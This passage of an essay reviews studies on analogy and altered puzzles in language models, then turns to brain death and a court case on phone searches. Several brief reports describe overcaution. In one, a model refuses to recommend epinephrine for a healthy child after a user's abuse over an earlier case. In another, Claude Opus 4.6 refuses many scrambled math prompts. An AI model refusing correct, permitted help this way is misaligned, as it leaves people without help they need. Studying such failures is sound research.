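This seems to conflict with a check that Lewis and Mitchell had run, but the two results are probably compatible because they concern different steps of the puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came next, or just before, in each new alphabet, and GPT-4 was nearly always right. Their longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), again found that models generally passed such checks. To solve the puzzle, a model first has to see that b is two places after k, and then go two places on from r. GPT-4 could usually find a letter's neighbour, which is similar to the second step, but could not reliably tell how far apart two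 letters were.

If GPT-4 fails because it has trouble counting, Webb and colleagues are right that its failures don't show an inability to see what the puzzle is about. But their reply concerns a later model with an extra tool, so it doesn't restore the original claim about GPT-3. It is also unclear why counting should be separate from solving the analogy, since someone who can't tell how far the letter moved hasn't found the relation yet.

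The reply supports the sufficiency claim in one respect. GPT-4's code turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers, in which 4 becomes 6 and the task is to find what 12 becomes. Webb and colleagues compare this to rerepresentation, in which people restate a problem in order to solve it. To restate this puzzle well, GPT-4 had to judge that each letter's position was relevant and its identity was not, and it did so without being told to. Still, the puzzle begins by printing an alphabet, which strongly hints that the order of letters matters.

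### Children and a list of symbols

The effect of unfamiliar material is easier to see in a comparison with children, because adults have little room to improve on these puzzles. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. All of them attempted the same five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, in the Greek alphabet and in a made-up list of keyboard symbols. In that list, for example, the percent sign came directly after the at sign, and an opening brace directly after the dollar sign. If the at sign at the end of one string became a percent sign, a dollar sign at the end of another should become an opening brace.

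| Share of puzzles solved | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Adults and children each did about equally well in all three, while every model got worse as the material became less familiar. GPT-4o was 23 percentage points ahead of the children in the Latin alphabet and 19 points behind them with symbols. A test using only the Latin alphabet would therefore have suggested that GPT-4o was better than an eight-year-old at this kind of reasoning.

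Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find neighbouring items in each list. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three, but its analogies still got worse, so trouble with the order of the list can't fully explain that model's decline. Llama had trouble with the symbol list in both tasks. Most models were also worse at moving two places along a list than one, which fits Webb and colleagues' point about counting.

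The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, which are short pieces of text. This left them no room to reason in words or write code, so the results show only how they respond immediately. Models that reason at length before answering would probably do better. But GPT-4 improved only partially when it reasoned in words, which suggests that room to reason may not be enough on its own.

### Finding a relation and applying it

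A model's answers alone can't show which step of an analogy went wrong. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal states of three models as they completed sentences such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

The researchers first removed every item for which the model lacked the necessary facts. A model had to name the author of each book when the question mentioned authorship directly. They also removed items that the model got right without the first pair, because "1984" alone may be enough to prompt the answer "Orwell". In the remaining items, the model knew who wrote both books and needed the analogy to see that authorship was what mattered.

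Lee and colleagues then used the model to put its own internal states into words. They copied the state at "Jane Austen" into another prompt whose examples led the model to name a relation, such as "capital of" for Japan and Tokyo. Facts about the individual names were present whether or not the model later answered correctly, but the relation between them appeared much less often when it answered wrongly.

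Some failures seem to occur because the model never encodes the relation. Lee and colleagues tested this on items that a model had got wrong. They replaced the first pair in each item with a pair from another item that had the same relation and that the model had got right. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

In the other cases, even a pair that had worked elsewhere didn't help. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model had encoded the relation but failed to pass it on to the second half of the sentence. So they copied the internal state from the second name in the sentence, the place of "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the halves. This intervention, called patching, corrected another 26 to 38 per cent of the remaining cases. For Gemma 7B, the model that gained most, the two interventions together corrected

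$$0.384 + (1 - 0.384) \times 0.381 \approx 0.62$$

of the wrong answers, compared with about 50 per cent for Llama 2 and 55 per cent for Qwen 2.5. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the one with the largest gain. But they show that a model can have a relation available and still not use it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation and have less trouble applying it once they have it.

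They also studied analogies between stories. The model had to choose between a story with the same structure as the original and one that shared many of its nouns. For each pair of stories, they matched every token in one with the token in the other whose internal state was most similar, and counted the matches that held in both directions. With *m* tokens in one story and *n* in the other, the alignment score is

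$$M = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

In one pair, for example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the models chose correctly, the original story was better aligned with the analogous story than with the one that shared its nouns, and when they chose wrongly, the reverse was often true. This correlation doesn't prove that alignment causes the right choice, but it is what one would expect if the models did something similar to Gentner's mapping and surface similarity sometimes interfered.

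These models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers can examine them because their developers published the parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't do for their leading models. The percentages probably don't carry over to those leading models, but the distinction between encoding a relation and applying it probably does, since any system that solves an analogy has to do both. A model that reasons in words may be able to avoid the bottleneck by writing "author of" and then working from its own text.

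### Stories that share a proverb

The limit Webb and colleagues found with stories about different subjects looks much smaller in newer models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one pair, the first story is about somebody remembering the hardships of starting a business, and the second is about a young presenter in a village who grows stronger with every obstacle. The model gets one story and 20 candidates, some with a similar setting but a different lesson, and scores how well each candidate matches.

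The main measure, mean average precision, rewards a model for ranking the true matches near the top. If a story has *k* true matches and the *i*-th of them appears at rank *r*, the average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

and the overall score is the mean over all stories. With three true matches at ranks 1, 2 and 6, for example, it is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6)/3, or about 0.83. This is close to what GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved, since both scored 0.82. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters scored only 0.35. A second measure shows how poor that is. Given one true match and one false one, the large models ranked the true match higher about 89 per cent of the time. The small models did so 49 and 45 per cent of the time, so they were no better than a coin toss.

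Failures by small or older models are therefore weak evidence of what language models in general can't do. In 2022, GPT-3 could hardly tell which of two stories had the same causes as a third story on a different subject. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, can find most of the stories with the same lesson in a set of 20. Anyone who cites the GPT-3 result as evidence of a permanent limit has to explain this improvement.

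McGovern and colleagues compare models only with one another, though, so their scores don't show how close 0.82 comes to what people would achieve. Some of the models' mistakes may also be reasonable, because stories written for two different proverbs can teach nearly the same lesson. The stories were public before these models came out, so the models may have trained on some of them. The task does show that large models recognize an old lesson in a new setting, which is what the sufficiency claim requires in many cases. But people repeat proverbs because the same kinds of situations keep coming up, so the task doesn't test situations that no existing lesson fits.

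McGovern and colleagues also tested whether a small Llama model could find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states scored 0.93, while the model itself scored 0.18 when prompted to do the task. But a rule that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, because parallel phrases in these sermons usually stand close together. The classifier may therefore have learned little more than which phrases were neighbours, so the gap between its score and the model's may not show that the model encodes a relation it can't apply.

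### Two stories and two business problems

In all these tests except the radiation problem with added stories, someone had already chosen the relevant source or guaranteed that a good match was available. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* tested the choice of a source more directly. In it, 199 business students and eight language models each read two stories before solving one of two business problems.

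Each of the two stories was the right source for one problem and the wrong source for the other. One was about the doctor and the tumour, this time with its solution, in which many weak rays converge. It matched a problem about getting supplies to a factory, which also called for splitting something up and bringing it together at the target. The other was about dolphins and illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived some selection. Swimmers whom dolphins push towards the shore live to report it, while those pushed out to sea do not. This story matched a problem about a personnel department's pilot study.

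About half of the students got a hint that they could use one of the stories, without being told which. The eight models, which included GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini, each solved both problems 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 answers. These are the numbers of students without a hint who reported using each story:

| Story and problem | Used the story | Did not use it |
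|---|---|---|
| Tumour story, factory problem (right match) | 3 | 45 |
| Tumour story, personnel problem (wrong match) | 4 | 55 |
| Dolphin story, personnel problem (right match) | 13 | 46 |
| Dolphin story, factory problem (wrong match) | 0 | 48 |

Two measures summarize such a table. Precision is the share of the matches someone made that were right, and recall is the share of the right matches that someone made:

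$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right matches made}}{\text{all matches made}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right matches made}}{\text{all right matches available}}$$

For the dolphin story, the students' precision was 13 out of 13 and their recall was 13 out of 59, or 22 per cent. For the tumour story, their precision was 3 out of 7, based on only seven people, and their recall was 3 out of 48, or 6 per cent. Students mostly failed by overlooking the useful story, as students did in 1980.

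Without a hint, most models had precision and recall near zero. With a hint, nearly all of them found every right match, but many also used the wrong story. Three of the eight models reason at length before answering, and these had the highest precision, reaching about 90 per cent. So the finding that models overlook few valid analogies holds only when they are told there is an analogy to find.

The models still solved more problems than the students. With a hint, the reasoning models found the intended solution in 60 to 100 per cent of their attempts, while 4 of 46 students solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 solved the personnel problem. The six-minute time limit may partly explain the students' low rates.

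Some of the wrong matches were superficial, as when the "targeted beams" in the tumour story led to a proposal for "targeted training programs". The reasoning models more often made a subtler mistake. In the story, the doctor splits one strong ray into several weaker ones. The models proposed separate training for each department based on this, on the grounds that one size does not fit all.

This is a failure to judge which features matter. Suppose a company tries out a training course. The employees who finish it do well, and the managers want to offer it to everyone. The most important fact is that the results leave out the employees who dropped out. In the dolphin story, the swimmers nobody hears from correspond to these employees. The tumour story has no missing cases, but a model can still map its strong ray onto the single course and its weaker rays onto courses for each department.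 The mapping is coherent, and the advice might be good in another company, but it doesn't address why the managers can't trust their results.

Gentner's preference for connected relations doesn't exclude this mapping, because the relations it carries over are connected. The model misjudges which relations in the personnel problem the solution depends on. Accepting a source always requires this kind of judgment, since using the tumour story means treating the size of the courses as the important feature and the missing employees as unimportant. A student who rejects the story has usually noticed, perhaps without being able to explain it, that the story is irrelevant to the company's problem.

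The hint itself may have caused some of the false matches because, according to the study, models tend to treat a hint about an analogy as an instruction to produce one. If so, the models relied too heavily on the user's hint to judge what mattered, whereas a colleague who heard "one of these stories might help" would feel free to answer that neither did.

The study is limited in that the researchers decided in advance which matches were right and used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether the solutions were correct, although its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human coders. The models tested also date from 2023 to 2025. The reasoning models were more precise, which suggests that newer models may accept fewer false matches.

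The study suggests that models should collect possible analogies and people should choose among them. This is plausible, but the students achieved their good precision on a small number of matches that they had thought of themselves. The study didn't test how well people choose among several analogies from a model, each with a fluent explanation of why it fits.

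## Do language models notice when one changed detail makes the familiar answer wrong?

A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers have argued about this case for decades, mostly about whether saving five lives justifies taking one. But if the five people are already dead, pulling the lever would kill someone and save nobody, so the dilemma no longer exists.

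Every part of the altered case is familiar, including the fact that nobody can save the dead, but one small detail changes how much the others matter. Five people on the track are normally a strong reason to pull the lever, but they are no reason to pull it if they are already dead. In nearly all precedents with a trolley, a lever and five people, the five are alive, so a system that goes by overall resemblance will weigh five lives against one. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) contains a similar variant, in which the trolley is heading away from the five.

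### Easier puzzles, worse answers

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants that resemble them but have different answers. They tested eleven models, including commercial ones released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 54 per cent and GPT-4o 30 per cent. The models often gave the answer to the original puzzle, or a justification that fitted only the original.

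Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible so that the answers became obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles" in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

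They can't, but the proof takes some thought. Let *p*, *y* and *m* be the numbers of purple, yellow and maroon chameleons. When a purple one meets a yellow one,

$$(p,\ y,\ m) \to (p-1,\ y-1,\ m+2)$$

The difference between *p* and *y* stays the same, and the difference between either of them and *m* changes by 3. The other meetings work the same way. If all the chameleons ended up one colour, the counts of the other two colours would both be 0, so their difference would be 0. Each meeting changes a difference by either 0 or 3, so that difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. But 13, 15 and 17 differ by 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all become one colour.

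The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and the whole island can turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it used the proof for the original puzzle. It found that the rule about multiples of 3 no longer excluded an all-maroon island, but didn't show how the chameleons could all turn maroon.

All ten models that answered both sets did worse on the unpuzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped most, from 79 to 18 per cent, and o3 dropped least, from 88 to 74 per cent. To test whether familiarity with the original puzzles contributed to the errors, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings without changing the logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet.

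| Share solved (64 puzzles) | Original | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better in the new setting, so at least part of the trouble came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. Unfamiliar material made models worse at letter-string problems in shuffled alphabets, but it helped here because a puzzle about football fans doesn't prompt them to recall the wrong proof.

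### Did the user make a mistake?

The drops were even larger in *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than twenty models on 158 pairs of simple Chinese text problems. In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The models scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems, and o1 fell from 86 to 30 per cent.

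One might defend the models by saying that they took the change for a mistake, which is sometimes a sensible reading. Suppose that for every person who really wants to know about cars driving apart, a thousand want to know when approaching cars will meet, and one in 200 of those writes the wrong word. Then five out of six people who ask about cars driving apart made a mistake, and it would be reasonable to answer the usual question, ideally while mentioning the assumption.

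Yan and colleagues tested this defence by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered problems rose only a little, to 41 per cent for o1, and were still 47 points below the original scores on average. So at most a small part of the failures came from models assuming that the user had misstated the problem.

### Riddles without a trick

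In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles like this one and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In their version of this riddle, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

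Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers also asked 100 adults at Princeton University to answer six questions each.

| Share answered correctly | Genuine riddles | Questions that only look like riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to the altered riddles, 91 per cent relied on a trick that wasn't there. People tended to make the opposite mistake and take genuine riddles literally. To test memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly.

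Questions that sound like riddles nearly always have a trick, so it is reasonable to expect one. But this only justifies looking for a trick. Someone who reads that the cowboy left on Monday can count the days and see that there isn't one.

The comparison with people is less clear than the table suggests. The researchers discarded the eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the people in the table mostly had no memorized answer, such as "the horse is called Friday," to mislead them when the cowboy leaves on Monday. The models also had to answer without their extended reasoning modes, while people had no time limit.

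Earlier comparisons have overstated human ability because of how they tested people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) revisits a study in which models had seemed worse than people at understanding simple English statements. When people could no longer reread the statement after seeing the question, they did much worse, and the model Falcon-180B-Chat scored higher than they did.

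### Habit in people and in models

A fairer comparison would give people a habit first. The psychologist Abraham Luchins did this in 1942 with 11 problems about measuring water with three jars. In a problem of this kind, the jars might hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the large jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice:

$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

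Luchins gave people several water-jar problems with the same solution, then asked them to measure out 20 units using jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. He found that practice with one method made people overlook the easier one. According to *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023), later studies replicated this and found similar effects with other kinds of problems.

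People are therefore not immune to the error that altered puzzles provoke in models, and a handful of practice problems is enough to cause it. Models bring habits from training, but they can also pick them up within a conversation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, gave models a record of earlier exchanges followed by a question that called for a different approach. One record contained number games in which the player has to reach 24, all solved by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The new numbers were 4, 1, 1 and 1, which need a factorial:

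$$4! \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 24$$

Gemini 3 Flash found this solution without the record, but kept trying the four basic operations when it had the record. Sticking to those operations is defensible in this example, since a player who has seen only basic operations may conclude that the rules allow no others. On 350 questions designed to trigger such habits, the model's average score fell from 71 to 44 when it saw the full record.

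This defence doesn't work for one of Wang and colleagues' medical examples. A user asks about a child in anaphylactic shock, the model recommends epinephrine, and the user responds with abuse because this child has a rare disorder that makes the drug dangerous. The user then asks about a different, healthy child who is in shock after a bee sting. The model refuses to recommend epinephrine, even though it is the correct treatment. Wang and colleagues also ran such cases without the abuse, keeping the medical facts the same, and the correctness score rose from 66 to 91. The model was told in both versions that this was a different child, but the user's anger changed its answer when it should have had no effect.

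### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models do better, but unevenly. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the look-alikes literally and answered 91 per cent of all questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy from genuine riddles to look-alikes.

Reasoning at length before answering usually helps. Among the variants in *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. But a model can reason its way back to the familiar answer. In Fibonacci's puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning concluded that their number would stay the same. A reasoning model decided that the infertility must be temporary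 and returned to the usual sequence.

The most encouraging results for strong models come from a test of a different ability, solving known problems presented in a strange form. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to decode them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 coped well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. Decoding restores the original problem and its original answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model notices when a changed detail in a familiar-looking puzzle changes the answer.

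The newest models now have little trouble with unaltered riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, on puzzles as people wrote them. Of the 75 riddles that all nine attempted without technical errors, 72 were solved by at least one model. Opus 5.5 failed 73 per cent of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with 28 per cent of puzzles overall, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. The studies of altered puzzles did not include models this recent.

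### Details that nobody mentions

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Unlike the trolley case, which states that the five people are dead, this question leaves the solver to work out that the car has to be at the car wash.

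In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed for a reason the request doesn't state. For example, somebody wants to pay with a photograph of banknotes or carry water in a slotted spoon, and the request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30 per cent. Some models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. The models mostly answered correctly when asked about the underlying facts on their own.

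These figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had made a model fail. Their test also contains only requests that cannot work, so a model that always raised an objection would score very well.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed their test to avoid this weakness. A model can recommend driving to the car wash because it has thought of the car, or because it always considers driving the safer advice. The two come apart when the person only wants to buy a gift card there and can walk. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Let *p* with the subscript A be the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, and *p* with the subscript R the share that respect it when it doesn't. The model's selectivity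 is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" gets every car-wash question right, but its selectivity is 0.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models acted on an absent requirement more often than they overlooked a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked a real requirement, yet it ranked only fourth in selectivity. Li and colleagues point out that the human figure is somewhat too high because they kept only scenarios on which their raters agreed.

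Models also still make the mistake that started the discussion, which is to overlook that an object has to be at the destination. They respected this requirement 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also examined how seven open-weight models reach their answers. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking, with a score *s* that is positive for walking and negative for driving. For comparison, they asked the same about a trip to a coffee shop. If a model understood that the car has to be there, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the two scores had nearly the same shape:

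$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here *d* is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving. The models simply added the effect of needing the car to the effect of distance, much as the receptionist's simplest formula added 3 points for a blood thinner whatever else was wrong with the patient. But the need for the car should make the distance irrelevant. Six of the models recommended walking. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving, but only because its score only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. That score was 0.9, and a shift of −2.5 brings it to about −1.6.

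The two studies disagree about whether better instructions help. Wu and colleagues report that simple additions to the prompt close much of the gap. Li and colleagues tried three such additions on four models, and selectivity improved slightly in only one of the twelve combinations. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it follow more requirements that didn't apply. The disagreement probably comes from the scoring, since a prompt that makes a model more likely to find fault with any request looks like an improvement when every request has a hidden flaw.

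Stating the requirement helps the models that tend to miss it. For the three models that gained most, for example, a clause saying that the couch is too heavy to carry raised scores by 11 to 16 points more than an irrelevant clause about its cover did. Even when a detail is stated, models sometimes still give the answer that fits a familiar pattern.

### What a right answer would show

A wrong answer counts against a model only if the question has one right answer, and some altered puzzles have more than one. In one variant from *PHANTOM RECALL*, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen, but the variant is set on a hot day. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the open question too loose, so they asked instead whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or the dog was bald. They reworded 43 variants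 to narrow the possible answers. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* also includes puzzles with several plausible answers, along with instructions to find the simplest one.

Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept only the intended answers but found that others were also valid. Accepting them raised people's score on genuine riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent. Under both scoring rules, models did better on genuine riddles and people did better on look-alikes, so ambiguity doesn't explain the main result.

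The remaining failures are evidence against particular models more than against the claim that recombining familiar parts is enough. People have plenty of precedents for needing a car at a car wash, and the models could usually supply such facts when Wu and colleagues asked for them directly. A defender of the claim can reasonably say that the models had the parts and combined them badly. A pass would support the claim more directly, by showing that a system can let one detail override what the others would usually suggest.

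But it would support only part of the claim. The altered puzzles state the decisive detail in the text, and even the car-wash question depends on common knowledge. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the same action. This makes the scoring fair but removes cases where people do not yet agree on what should matter.

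## What if the new thing is which features matter?

Every altered puzzle contains a detail that clearly matters once somebody notices it. The main objection to the sufficiency claim concerns different cases, where people can see all the details but still cannot tell from their precedents which ones matter.

### Features that always occurred together

Suppose that features A and B occurred together in every precedent that contained either, and that people scored all those cases 10 and all other cases 0. If the effects add, the precedents fix only the sum of the two weights:

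$$w_A + w_B = 10$$

Weights of 10 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do 0 and 10, or 15 and −5. The first case with A but without B should score $w_A$, which could be 10, 0 or 15. More precedents of the old kind don't help determine it, because each one repeats the same equation. The trouble here comes from separating familiar parts, whereas with bleach and ammonia it came from combining them for the first time.

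A system that has learned from such precedents will still give an answer. One common method starts both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps until the predictions fit. Since A and B always appear together, each step changes both weights equally, and both end at 5. The new case then scores 5, though it would score 10 if only A mattered and 0 if only B mattered. The precedents are equally consistent with all three scores, so the 5 comes from the fitting method.

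Sometimes a person can find out which features matter by testing them. The householder whose reliable plumbers were all both local and expensive can hire the cheap local one and see whether the tap still drips. This works because whether the tap drips doesn't depend on what she thinks matters in a plumber. Such a test doesn't help when people have to decide what ought to count.

### Brain death

For most of history, heartbeat, breathing and brain function ended within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide whether death depended on the heart or the brain. Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) explains that the brain soon died once the heart and breathing had stopped, which made the lack of a heartbeat an accurate enough criterion of death.

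The mechanical ventilator separated heartbeat from brain function. It pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe, and a heart that gets oxygen can keep beating without the brain.

| | Heart beats | Brain functions | Verdict from precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living person | yes | yes | alive |
| Corpse | no | no | dead |
| Patient on a ventilator after total brain failure | yes | no | unclear |

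A committee of ten physicians, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian wrote the Harvard report. The committee's chairman, Henry Beecher, had persuaded the medical school's dean early in 1968 that the matter was urgent, according to *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (Harvard Gazette, 2018). The committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient must not respond even to intense pain, must show no reflexes, and must make no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps confirm the diagnosis. Doctors must repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and drugs such as barbiturates, which can produce the same signs.

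The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new definition of death. The first was that patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had failed were a great burden on their families, hospitals and people who needed the beds. The second was that obsolete criteria could lead to controversy over organs for transplantation. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, and Truog recalls people asking whether donors were already dead when surgeons removed their hearts or whether the removal killed them.

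These reasons for wanting to call the patient dead don't show that he is. Nobody would normally treat a family's exhaustion or a stranger's need for a kidney as evidence that someone has died. The committee also argued that an organ that has permanently stopped functioning is for all practical purposes dead. That is plausible for the brain, but it is equally true of the kidneys, and a person whose kidneys have failed is alive. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a person is dead when their brain is.

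The burdens could also be relieved another way. The report cites a 1957 address by Pope Pius XII, who held that doctors need not continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely in hopeless cases. On that view, a doctor may turn off the ventilator while the patient is still alive and let him die. Only the need to take organs from a body with a beating heart required the patient to be dead first.

The committee had one precedent that seemed directly relevant. Hugh Smith died in a car accident in Arkansas in 1957, and his wife Lucy died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner argued that both had lost their "power to will" in the accident and had therefore died together. The state's Supreme Court dismissed the claim and considered it beyond dispute that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The report doesn't establish whether Lucy Smith would have met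 the committee's criteria. The committee described this decision at length but recommended a different rule.

It also advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was still alive under the law of the time. So a doctor who follows the report and a doctor who follows the Arkansas court can watch the same events and disagree about whether the patient died before or after someone turned off the ventilator.

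The committee thought no new statute was needed, because American courts treated death as a question of fact for physicians, but legislators acted anyway. Under a model law of 1981, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. De Georgia finds in *History of brain death as death* that brain death is now widely accepted worldwide, though many of the controversies remain open. Truog thinks the committee knew how to tell that a patient would never wake up, but he doesn't find it entirely intuitive that such a patient is dead.

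The dispute still affects families. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after throat surgery. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections to brain death. Until 2018 she was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey.

Everything the committee considered was familiar, including comas, grief and hospital beds, so the description claim holds. But the weight claim doesn't help, because heartbeat and brain function had never had separate weights to carry over.

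### A phone in an arrested man's pocket

Judges face similar cases when a new kind of object appears, and they have to explain their decisions in writing. In 2009 police in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, found two guns in his car and arrested him. An officer took a smartphone from his pocket. At the police station a detective searched it without a warrant and found a photograph of Riley beside a car that police suspected had been involved in a shooting. A court later convicted him over that shooting.

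American police usually need a warrant to search somebody's belongings, but an arrest is an exception. The law firm newsletter *The Supreme Court's Landmark "Cell Phone" Privacy Decision* recounts that in Chimel v. California (1969), officers arrested a man at home and searched the whole house, including the attic and garage. The US Supreme Court ruled that they could search only the man and the area within his reach, to find weapons and to stop him from destroying evidence. In United States v. Robinson (1973), an officer found heroin in a cigarette packet in an arrested driver's pocket. The Court allowed the search without requiring the officer to show that the packet might have been dangerous.

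Until phones became small computers, the things police found in an arrested person's pockets were on his person and could reveal only a limited amount about him, because a pocket holds a few letters and photographs at most. A smartphone is also on his person, but it can reveal far more. Nobody could tell from Robinson alone which of these two features had justified the search, and judges disagreed. In 2009, Ohio's Supreme Court required a warrant to search a phone, while California's decided in 2011 that police could search phones like anything else they found on the person.

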